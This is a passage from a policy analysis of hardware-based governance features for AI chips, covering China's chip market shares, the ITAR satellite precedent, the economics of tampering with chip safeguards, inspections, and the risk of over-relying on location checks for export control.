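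If Egan is right that Beijing will build its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones, China should not move much faster because American firms lose some sales over a governance feature. But Egan also thinks export controls have damaged American firms' reputation as trusted suppliers, so American policy has some effect on what Chinese companies plan.

An operating licence would also make selling a chip less like selling a generator, because the seller would keep control of the chip, much as an electricity company controls its supply. That control would give Washington the lasting influence that Egan says ordinary chip sales lack, but it would also give Beijing a better reason to refuse the chips.

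### Market share

The most widely reported figures come from the market research firm IDC, whose reports Reuters has seen. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives the figures for 2025, when suppliers shipped about 4 million AI chips (or "accelerator cards") in China. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) has newer figures.

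| Maker | Cards shipped, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | about 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 3% | 4% |

Many accounts say that Nvidia's share fell from 95 percent to 55 percent. The 95 percent figure comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, not from IDC. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes the Associated Press interview in which he gave it. Huang was describing the time before export controls and didn't say how Nvidia had measured its share. It is clear enough that the share fell, but the two figures may not measure the same market.

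IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, more than from any other maker. Huang has also said that Nvidia's share there "dropped to zero", and Brookings wrote the same about all American companies in June 2026, but the "zero" probably refers only to Nvidia's most powerful chips.

Nvidia's share fell partly because it shipped 44 percent fewer chips than a year earlier, a drop of roughly 530,000. Huawei's shipments rose by less than 272,000, so its growth replaced at most about half of what Nvidia lost. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's trouble to American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the need for Chinese import approval, and does not list governance features as a cause.

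### Production limits

Counting chips makes China look closer to self-sufficiency than it is, because Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei has been using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030, but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind.

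Manufacturing capacity is less of a problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of its AI processors. But SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. A Huawei AI chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished product, compared with about three at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies still buy much of their chipmaking equipment abroad.

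These limits weaken the argument in the short run. If Huawei cannot get enough memory, another customer who distrusts Nvidia does not help it make more chips. Over five or ten years, though, reliable demand could pay for new memory factories and better designs. More Chinese engineers would also have a reason to write software for Huawei's chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes a market where the shift to Chinese chips has gone furthest outside the most demanding work. Governance features on Nvidia's best chips would therefore affect the work for which Chinese companies currently have the fewest alternatives.

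### American satellites after 1999

American satellite makers dominated the world market in the 1990s. After two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, the manufacturers Hughes and Loral allegedly helped China find the causes, which raised fears that they had also helped its missile programme. Congress responded with a 1998 law that moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list back to the State Department's list of weapons, effective March 1999.

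The law covered satellite parts as well as whole satellites, and the president could not relax the controls as he could for other civilian goods. If a foreign company launched an American satellite, US officials had to monitor the technical discussions and the manufacturer had to pay for the monitoring, unless the launch took place in an allied country. The law firm Milbank explains that the rules for weapons exports, known as ITAR, also applied to any foreign product containing a controlled American part. A French company that used one such part could therefore need Washington's permission to sell its own satellite.

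In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without American parts. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that the Arab operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over Lockheed Martin in 2003, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Telesat of Canada also ordered from Astrium because it was tired of the paperwork. China stopped buying satellites covered by the American rules and developed its own, the DFH-4, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela.

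The American share of the market fell on every common measure. The last row below is from Mowry (2000), in *A Strangled Industry*, and the rest are from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth, were the main type of large communications satellite.

| What the US share measures | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
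|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |
| New contracts for geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) | no figure |

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that the rules get too much of the blame. The telecommunications industry crashed in the early 2000s, and Europe and China had their own reasons to expand in space. Companies also record revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order, so much of the early fall came from satellites that customers had ordered before the law changed. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite was not launched until 2005. By 2013 its successor had dropped the product line, which turned out to contain American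 parts. The American share of revenue had also recovered to 69 percent by then, while the strict rules were still in force.

Hoffner makes a strong case that ITAR-free satellites did not cause the decline, but a weaker case that the rules as a whole did not, because Arabsat and Telesat could avoid the rules by buying an ordinary European satellite. Mowry's figures also count contracts, which avoids the problem that revenue arrives late. They show a steep fall within about a year, though seven months of orders is a small sample. The American share later recovered, so the damage was not permanent, but Hoffner accepts that the share might have been higher still without the rules.

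American companies, which had an interest in blaming the rules, told the Air Force study that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about 17 percent of their actual foreign sales. An industry association put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that strict controls put American manufacturers at a disadvantage and did not stop other countries from developing satellites. Congress repealed the requirement in January 2013.

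The government refused less than 1 percent of ITAR licence applications in those four years, and companies blamed the lost sales mainly on slow processing. A location check that got a buyer's export licence approved faster could therefore help keep sales, but any feature that adds another approval could lose them. An operating licence is most like the rule on American parts, because both let the US government keep some control over a product after its sale.

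Europe already made good satellites, however, so annoyed customers could switch with their next order. No foreign company can yet replace Nvidia for a developer training a large model, so the satellite precedent is a better guide to what might happen once one can.

### Separating the causes

Governance features did not start China's chip programme, and Nvidia can lose much of the Chinese market without them. The evidence so far doesn't show how much faster China would build its own chips if American chips had to carry these features. China's summons of Nvidia in 2025 is little help in estimating this, because too much else changed at the same time. Nvidia's latest setback is also hard to interpret because, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the company did not explain why it stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026.

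Nvidia's new location requirement for neoclouds outside the United States may provide better evidence. But Nvidia announced it only 11 days after the latest American export rule took effect, so a Malaysian company that now turns to Huawei could be reacting to either. A European neocloud with no Chinese customers would be a better test, because the location requirement applies to it and the new export rule largely does not. If Huawei has no chips to spare, though, such a company might want to switch but be unable to, and its purchases would not show that it wanted to.

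## Must the safeguards be unbreakable to be worth having?

A safeguard can stop ordinary smuggling without being unbreakable, as long as every chip is expensive to break, not only the first. It won't stop a government that wants the chips for military purposes and doesn't mind being caught, because that government can pay almost any price to break them. If a government has signed an agreement and wants to appear to keep it, seals and occasional inspections may be enough.

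### The two positions

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website sets the more demanding standard ("HEG" stands for hardware-enabled guarantee). By this standard, a safeguard that a state can defeat is useless against states. The memo argues that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure that "no credible efforts would be able to flout such rules", because otherwise everyone would still worry mainly about who will release more powerful AI first.

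The more lenient view is that a safeguard is worth having if defeating it costs more than the attacker would gain. CNAS says that a protective enclosure can be a strong deterrent without being completely tamper-proof, if tampering is expensive or might destroy the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that such features will reduce the number of smuggled chips that work but will not replace export controls.

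The disagreement is partly about aims. If smugglers move 100,000 chips and a safeguard makes 80,000 of them useless, export officials have done very well. A treaty could still fail if the other 20,000 are enough to train a forbidden model.

### Three settings

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. O'Gara and colleagues use the same definitions. The examples and last column in the table below apply these definitions to AI chips.

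| Setting | The attacker | Example | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very afraid of discovery | A company that depends on its regulator's goodwill | Ordinary commercial protection |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends heavily but wants to stay hidden | A government secretly breaking a treaty | Tamper evidence, with inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and doesn't care who knows | A government with smuggled chips in its own laboratory | Tamper-proofing that can withstand that government |

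Even a weak check can work on a company that is very worried about being caught. Satellite positions are easy to fake, but IAPS thinks satellite positioning is probably secure enough for such a company.

The same government can belong in different rows. If it obtained smuggled chips, it could take them apart without worrying about inspectors. If it signed a treaty limiting AI training, it would have good reason to hide any tampering from the other parties.

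A commercial smuggler doesn't fit well into any row. Once the chips are in a workshop in Shenzhen, no American inspector will see them, so the smuggler doesn't need to hide the tampering. But the smuggler won't spend more on tampering than the chips will bring in.

Today's chips are not ready for the harder settings. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that researchers with physical access have defeated the protected hardware in current commercial products. Gloria Z does not think a large number of known flaws proves the approach hopeless, because all complex systems have bugs, and secret designs slow the research that would find them.

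### What it costs to break a design

Suppose a smuggler spends $5 million working out how to defeat a chip's operating licence, then uses the method on 10,000 chips. The research costs $500 per chip. If the work needed on each chip costs another $200, the total is $700. If that work costs $5,000, perhaps because a specialist has to open every chip, the total is $5,500. A smuggler who would otherwise make $3,000 on each chip would pay $700 but not $5,500.

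These costs are invented, but real cases suggest how many chips they might be spread across. CNAS describes one smuggler with 2,400 chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each. AI Frontiers reports a very rough estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled into China in a year.

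| Chips that share the $5 million | Total per chip, with $200 of work on each | Total per chip, with $5,000 of work on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,200 | $10,000 |
| 2,400 | $2,283 | $7,083 |
| 6,400 | $981 | $5,781 |
| 10,000 | $700 | $5,500 |
| 100,000 | $250 | $5,050 |

If the attack takes $200 of work on each chip, it is profitable for anyone with more than about 1,800 chips. If it takes $5,000, a smuggler who would otherwise make $3,000 per chip loses money, however many chips they have.

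But if a shortage raised the smuggler's profit from $3,000 to $10,000 a chip, even the $5,500 attack would pay. A safeguard may therefore stop deterring smugglers even if nobody has found a better way to attack it.

The risk of destroying chips during an attack can matter more than the cost of the attack itself. The $700 attack leaves a profit of $2,300 per chip, or $23 million on 10,000 chips. If the smuggler paid $25,000 for each chip, ruining about 820 of the 10,000, or 8 percent, would wipe out that profit. This is a good reason to make hardware "tamper-respondent", O'Gara and colleagues' term for hardware that reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

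### Class breaks

An attack that costs $5 million the first time and $200 after that is a class break, because one success opens every chip of the same design. The $5 million gives little protection because many smugglers can split it or buy the method from whoever finds it, so someone with 50 chips doesn't have to repeat the research. Matt Blaze's attack on the Clipper Chip was similar because it relied on a checksum that every chip of that design used.

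Making the research harder is therefore an expensive way to deter smugglers. To raise the total cost per chip from $700 to $3,000 for 10,000 chips, the designer would have to make the research cost $28 million. To reach $3,000 per chip for 100,000 chips, the research would have to cost $280 million. Raising the cost of the work on each chip from $200 to $3,000 would be enough for any number of chips.

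If every chip has its own secret key, a thief who extracts one key can imitate only one chip. Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip without a stored key. Before sale, the maker would run tests that measure small manufacturing differences between chips and record the results. Later, a server would rerun the tests on the chip and compare the new results with the recorded ones.

Firmware is especially exposed to class breaks because all chips of the same design run much the same code. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie proposed an operating licence that uses only firmware, and roughly estimated that a first working version would take three months and a more robust one six. Petrie later wrote that such designs could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single weak point.

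A chipmaker can often repair firmware with an update, but a smuggler has no reason to install one. The security module proposed by CNAS would force the update by blocking any chip that lacked current firmware. This would work only on chips whose module the smuggler had not already defeated.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks among each chip's working circuits to make every chip expensive to break. Each block controls something simple but essential, such as which way a piece of data travels.

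When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its part of the chip switched off. To get a licence that adds to the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the issuer to sign. An old licence won't work because the number is new each time. In the main design, the block stores only the issuer's public key, so an attacker who reads its memory finds no secret to steal.

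An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to compromise a computer system. Petrie's design is meant to reverse this advantage. To use the chip, an attacker would have to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

Suppose an attacker has to alter 5,000 blocks, and each alteration has a 99.99 percent chance of leaving the chip intact. The chip then has about a 61 percent chance of surviving all of them (0.9999^5,000). The attacker would ruin about 39 percent of the chips, far more than the 8 percent that wiped out the smuggler's profit. If each alteration had a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip intact, fewer than 1 chip in 100 would survive.

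This calculation assumes the attacker has to defeat each block separately. But identical blocks have identical flaws, so one mistake in how they check signatures could open all of them at once. Someone who stole the issuer's key could sign licences without touching the chip. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, and requiring several parties to approve each licence. Auditors would also take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

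Petrie has published a design but no tested chip. Faulty blocks could stop an honest owner's work. Each chip would also send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which an air-gapped data centre might not want to release. The design is promising against physical tampering, but its resistance to a shared flaw depends much more on how different the blocks are than on how many there are.

### Why the sum fails for a state

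Petrie's main imagined attacker is a secret, non-government project with $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 each, four times the price of a $25,000 chip. Petrie treats an open attack by a government as a more ambitious case, because a government may have helped design or make the chips and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

A government also doesn't need to make a profit. Unlocking 10,000 chips at $5,500 each costs $55 million. A smuggler would give up, because the chips would bring in only $30 million in profit, but a government that expected a military advantage would compare the cost with its defence budget. Unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $505 million, about a fifth of the price of the chips themselves. Even raising the unlocking cost to $25,000 a chip would only double the total price per chip, and a government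 that already buys on the black market might accept that.

Equipment may limit a government's ability to unlock chips more than money does. Suppose that unlocking one chip takes a week on a specialised machine. Unlocking 10,000 chips would keep about 200 machines busy for a year. A government could buy the machines, but it would wait months to use many of the chips, and rivals might have newer ones by then. O'Gara and colleagues warn that some of the equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper, so this delay will probably shrink.

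A safeguard that a state can defeat still has some use against that state, because a year's delay could matter in a military competition. But a delay does not provide the assurance that the *flex HEGs memo* calls for.

Tamper-proof chips may be years away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as medium and estimates a timeline of one to five years. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

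Even a perfect enclosure would not settle whether the chip's maker can be trusted. Anyone with a maker's certifying key can fake a chip's reports, and a government might obtain that key from a cooperative chipmaker in its own country. Gloria Z doubts that treaty parties would accept hardware whose makers are all headquartered in one country, and thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot properly check how chips are designed and made.

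### Seals and inspections

A safeguard can be weaker if it is tamper-evident, because an attacker has to break it without leaving a mark. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for AI chips, and compares it with the checks of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies a similar standard to secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. The paper's verification methods work only if secure boot is at least tamper-evident, though tamper-proofing would help.

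Inspectors can make up for a weaker seal by checking more chips, and they don't have to check every one. Suppose a government tampers with 500 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre. Inspectors who check 60 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 500. If the seal shows only half of all tampering, the chance falls to about 78 percent, but checking 120 chips brings it back to about 95 percent.

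Smaller violations are harder to find. Gloria Z calculates that 1 percent of the computing power in a 10,000-chip data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days. If a government got that computing power by tampering with 100 chips, inspectors who checked 60 would have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one. They would have to check about 300 to reach 95 percent, and visit more often than once every 100 days to stop the training in time.

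In another version of Gloria Z's example, the data centre's operator could run approved software in one protected environment and forbidden software in another on the same chip. A seal wouldn't reveal this, because nobody would have opened the chip. Inspectors would need some way to account for all the chip's work, such as a meter.

Seals don't help much with smuggled chips, because inspectors can't visit the chips to check them. An inspector might notice that the chips are missing from their declared site, but a location check could reveal that too. Inspections also work only if the attacker fears the penalty, and an openly adversarial government may not.

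Some researchers would rely less on the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, requires guards, access controls and inspections, so that seals and signing keys are never the only protection. Such a scheme could work with existing AI chips, but only at sites the inspectors know about. It also reduces the danger of an unnoticed break in the safeguards, which can do more harm than a known one.

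### AI that finds flaws

AI systems that find software flaws mainly reduce the cost of the first break. If they cut the smuggler's research bill from $5 million to $500,000, the $700 attack would cost $250 per chip and would be profitable for anyone with more than about 180 chips. The $5,500 attack would still cost $5,050 per chip. These AI systems are therefore another reason to make every chip expensive to break.

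AI could also reduce the work of attacking each chip, though probably by less, since someone still has to handle the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues report that machine learning already helps attackers extract information from chips despite established defences.

Chipmakers can use similar tools, and they have the advantage of seeing the full design before production. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys research on this. Finding flaws early matters most for circuits, because an update can't rewire a finished chip. Small circuits are also easier to check thoroughly. O'Gara and colleagues think mathematically proving every component secure is probably unfeasible, but may be worthwhile for the most critical ones. Petrie's small blocks look like good candidates.

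After a chip is sold, its safeguard's useful life depends on whether the chipmaker can repair flaws as fast as attackers find them. If attackers find a usable flaw every two years and the chipmaker takes 60 days to repair each one, the chips are exposed about 8 percent of the time. If AI helps attackers find a flaw every six months and repairs still take 60 days, the figure rises to 33 percent. If AI also cuts the repair time to 10 days, it falls to about 5 percent.

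These percentages apply only to chips that receive the repairs. A smuggler can keep a chip on old firmware until someone finds a flaw, then use that flaw to disable the safeguard permanently. Better flaw-finding could therefore make chips in declared data centres safer while making smuggled ones easier to unlock. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that newer generations of chips will bring stronger protection as they replace older ones, but they will not repair a smuggled chip, and its owner can keep using it for as long as it is worth the cost of the electricity.

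## Can a safeguard that fails be worse than none?

A failed safeguard can be worse than none, but only if people rely on it. For example, a broken location check does harm if BIS approves riskier exports or cuts inspections because it believes the check works.

### Visible failures, hidden failures and misreadings

A safeguard that fails visibly costs money but doesn't mislead anyone. If the servers that time the chips' replies break down, for example, BIS knows that it can no longer check where the chips are. It can send inspectors or hold back new licences until the servers work again.

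A hidden failure is more dangerous than a visible one. If smugglers had extracted a chip's key, BIS could keep receiving correctly signed replies from Malaysia while the chip was in Shanghai.

A check can also work and still mislead people who think it proves more than it does. A quick reply shows that a chip is near a server, but not who is using it. Joseph Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

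Nvidia ran into the same difficulty when it tried to police Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of customers it would no longer supply. Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that it had cut Megaspeed off, but Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the ban, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. The list may therefore have stopped every direct sale without cutting off Megaspeed's supply.

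Nvidia also inspected Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that the teams had found no evidence for the claims of diversion, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). But some equipment was still in boxes, and Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the teams open some of them. Nvidia's lawyer halted shipments after hearing this, which was better than accepting the clean result. In November 2026 Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) described a rack of restricted chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to someone who had worked for Megaspeed. Gigabyte, which made the server, said it had shipped it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

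### What a good report is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that BIS tracks 10,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them. The other 9,000 are where they should be. On any check, 98 percent of those 9,000 report "in place" and the rest fail for harmless reasons. If the check is sound, 5 percent of the diverted chips also report "in place".

BIS then gets 8,820 good reports from honest chips and 50 from diverted ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a chip with a good report is a diverted one is the number of false good reports divided by the number of all good reports:

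50 ÷ (50 + 8,820) = 0.6 percent

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that smugglers have secretly defeated the check, so that 98 percent of diverted chips report "in place" too. The average number of false good reports rises to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 980 = 236:

236 ÷ (236 + 8,820) = 2.6 percent

That is over four times the risk that BIS believes it is taking.

| State of the check | Diverted chips with good reports | Chance that a chip with a good report is a diverted one | Failed reports |
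|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50 | 0.6% | 1,130 |
| 20 percent chance of defeat | 236 on average | 2.6% | 944 on average |
| Defeated | 980 | 10% | 200 |

If it is certain that smugglers have defeated the check, a good report provides no evidence against diversion, because the chance of diversion is still 10 percent. But BIS would see failed reports drop from 1,130 to 200 and might conclude that smuggling had collapsed.

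Following up on the failed reports wouldn't correct this mistake. If the check had been defeated, 20 of the 200 failures, or 10 percent, would come from diverted chips. If the check were sound and smugglers really had cut back to 20 chips in 10,000, BIS would see about 219 failures, about 9 percent of them from diverted chips. The two situations look almost the same unless someone also inspects chips with good reports.

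### Chips that stay silent for innocent reasons

A chip that has not been smuggled may fail to respond because it is awaiting installation, under repair or in an air-gapped data centre. The boxed equipment at Megaspeed's sites could have had an innocent explanation, but a smuggler would give the same explanation.

With the numbers above and a reliable check, 84 percent of failed reports come from diverted chips, so investigators would have good reason to pursue them. That share falls quickly if undiverted chips fail more often. IAPS thought honest owners might fail a strict version of the test more than half the time without better calibration. If half of the undiverted chips failed, BIS would have 5,450 failed reports, and only 17 percent would come from diverted chips. Investigators might start to assume that every failure had an innocent explanation.

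The result also depends on how common smuggling is, which nobody knows well. If smugglers had diverted only one chip in a hundred, about two-thirds of the failed reports would come from chips that had not been smuggled, even with a failure rate of 2 percent.

Repeating the check would help with temporary faults. If honest chips failed at random, 2 percent would fail one check but only 0.04 percent would fail two in a row. Repeating the check would not help with air-gapped chips, which would fail every time.

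### Is chip tracking a mirage?

Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, thinks honest companies would spend their time reporting false positives while smugglers carried on as before. Hoefer calls this "regulatory theater" and would prefer better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud companies. In the July 2025 letter that Transformer quotes, the chip industry's trade groups also doubted that the Chip Security Act would achieve its goals.

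Some of Hoefer's technical criticism doesn't apply to the method that most supporters now propose. Hoefer says smugglers can route location pings through proxy networks. That can fool a system that relies on internet addresses, but a proxy can't make a distant chip's signed reply arrive sooner. Hoefer's criticism of what officials would conclude from the replies is much stronger. CSIS similarly asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions.

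Vetting can create false assurance too. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Companies later shipped it billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper. A location check would not have corrected that mistake.

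### When reliance increases smuggling

Supporters promote location checks partly as a reason to allow more exports. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, says the checks would free BIS from choosing between broad restrictions and large-scale diversion. Allowing more exports in return for location checks is attractive if the checks work.

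Suppose BIS allows 100,000 chips a year into countries where diversion is a risk, and smugglers divert 10 percent of them. A check that works halves that to 5 percent, because BIS can cut off a supplier whose first shipment disappears. If smugglers defeat the check, the share stays at 10 percent. The table shows what happens if BIS then allows more exports.

| Chips exported | Diverted if the check is sound | Diverted if it is defeated | Average with a 20 percent chance of defeat |
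|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 150,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |

Without any check, smugglers would get 10,000 chips. An official who trusts the check completely would think BIS could double exports before diversion rose above that level. If smugglers have a 20 percent chance of defeating the check, average diversion exceeds 10,000 once exports grow by more than two-thirds. If they have already defeated it, any increase in exports pushes diversion above the 10,000 chips they would have gotten without a check.

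Relaxed licensing would also admit buyers whom BIS used to refuse, and they may be riskier. If smugglers would divert 20 percent of the additional chips without a check, and a sound check again halved that rate, average diversion would pass 10,000 chips once exports grew by only one-third.

BIS might still accept some extra diversion in return for many more legitimate sales, but it needs a realistic estimate of the risk to make that choice. Burga's conditional scheme, proposed on rebuilding.tech, mostly avoids the problem because it would not raise any existing limit.

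### Iraq's nuclear programme

Nuclear inspectors encountered this problem decades ago. Iraq had joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Carnegie Endowment, it also ran a secret weapons programme for more than ten years, separate from its declared civilian work. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* cites an estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Its cost was first estimated at about $5 billion, and later at twice that. Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

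Before the war, inspectors could check whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had little power to check whether they were complete. Iraq hid some of its weapons work from them at its Tuwaitha research centre, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*. The IAEA also visited countries like Iraq relatively rarely, which the Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* blames on a schedule based on the number and type of nuclear facilities. It argues that the schedule should also take into account a government's record of compliance.

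A location check could likewise be accurate but incomplete. It could be right about every chip on BIS's list and still provide no information about chips that aren't on it, such as older H100s already in China.

Iraq is weak evidence that the world would have been safer without inspections, because without them Iraq could have used its declared nuclear material for weapons with less risk of discovery. The mistake was to assume that a clean result at the declared sites applied to the whole country. The Carnegie Endowment says the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program shocked the world, which suggests that many governments had made this mistake.

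The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 gave inspectors in Iraq much greater powers. A participant in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, an interview recorded for PNNL, a US government laboratory, called them "dream conditions for verification". Few countries would accept such conditions unless they had just lost a war.

South Africa again raised the question of whether a country had declared everything. In 1993 it disclosed that it had built nuclear weapons, and SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, reports that the country had secretly dismantled seven devices by 1991. Experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, according to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. Countries that adopt the protocol must give the IAEA more information and wider access, but a government with something to hide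 can refuse to adopt it. BIS has an advantage here because it can make inspections a condition of getting the chips.

### How to use a check that might be broken

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* warns that location checks have significant shortcomings and recommends treating their results as leads for inspectors to follow up. AI Frontiers similarly argues that even an insecure check could give BIS an early signal of suspicious activity. Under this approach, inspectors would investigate failed reports without relaxing their scrutiny of chips with good ones. But BIS could not approve many more sales based on good reports alone, so it would have to give up some of the easier exports that supporters promise.

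Inspectors would also have to visit some chips with good reports. In the first example, a random sample of 100 such chips would include, on average, fewer than one diverted chip if the check worked and ten if smugglers had defeated it. Inspectors should spread their visits over many sites because smugglers usually divert whole shipments.

The visits also need to be unannounced. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March 2026 version of the bill lists "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal training, but the Supermicro case supports the worry, since the smugglers allegedly filled a site with replica servers. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipping the chips, even where it requires its location tool.

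A second check adds little if the same attack defeats both. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of diverted chips together miss only 1 percent if they are independent, but they could still miss 10 percent if both rely on the same stolen key. An inspector should therefore do more than check a chip's signature, for example by also giving the chip a computing task that a cheaper machine could not finish in time.

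Public testing would reduce the chance of a hidden failure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that most high-performance chips, including AI chips, appear to lack external "red teaming", in which leading security experts attack a product to find its flaws. CSET's proposal would let companies test different location checks before BIS decided whether to require one. If testing cut the chance of a secret defeat from 20 to 5 percent, the risk remaining after a good report would fall from 2.6 to 1.1 percent.

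The Chip Security Act would leave location data with companies. This protects customers' privacy, but a chipmaker could lose a valuable customer by reporting it. To avoid such conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

Before it relaxes any export limits, BIS should decide what it will do if the check fails. It could promise to restore the old limits for a chip model within 30 days of someone demonstrating a working attack. The November 2026 rule names penalties, such as import restrictions and new licence requirements, for countries that tolerate evasion, but BIS promises only to "consider" them.

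If BIS had relied on the check to double allowed exports to 200,000 chips a year, each month that its defeat went unnoticed would give smugglers over 800 more chips than they would have got without the check. Even after someone noticed, BIS would face pressure to keep accepting the reports, because chipmakers and their customers would depend on the extra sales. The pressure would be greatest if a firmware update couldn't fix the flaw, because the hardware would then need replacing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that this could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

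## How do chip features compare with inspecting data centres and supervising cloud providers?

A location check is probably the cheapest way to find out where a million AI chips are, but it can't show who is using them. Cloud companies know much more about who uses their chips, and since November 2026 American export rules have relied on them to keep Chinese companies from renting chips those companies are not allowed to buy. Inspections and intelligence work are harder to extend to large numbers of chips, and are most useful for following up suspicions and finding chips that are offline or in transit.

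### A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia

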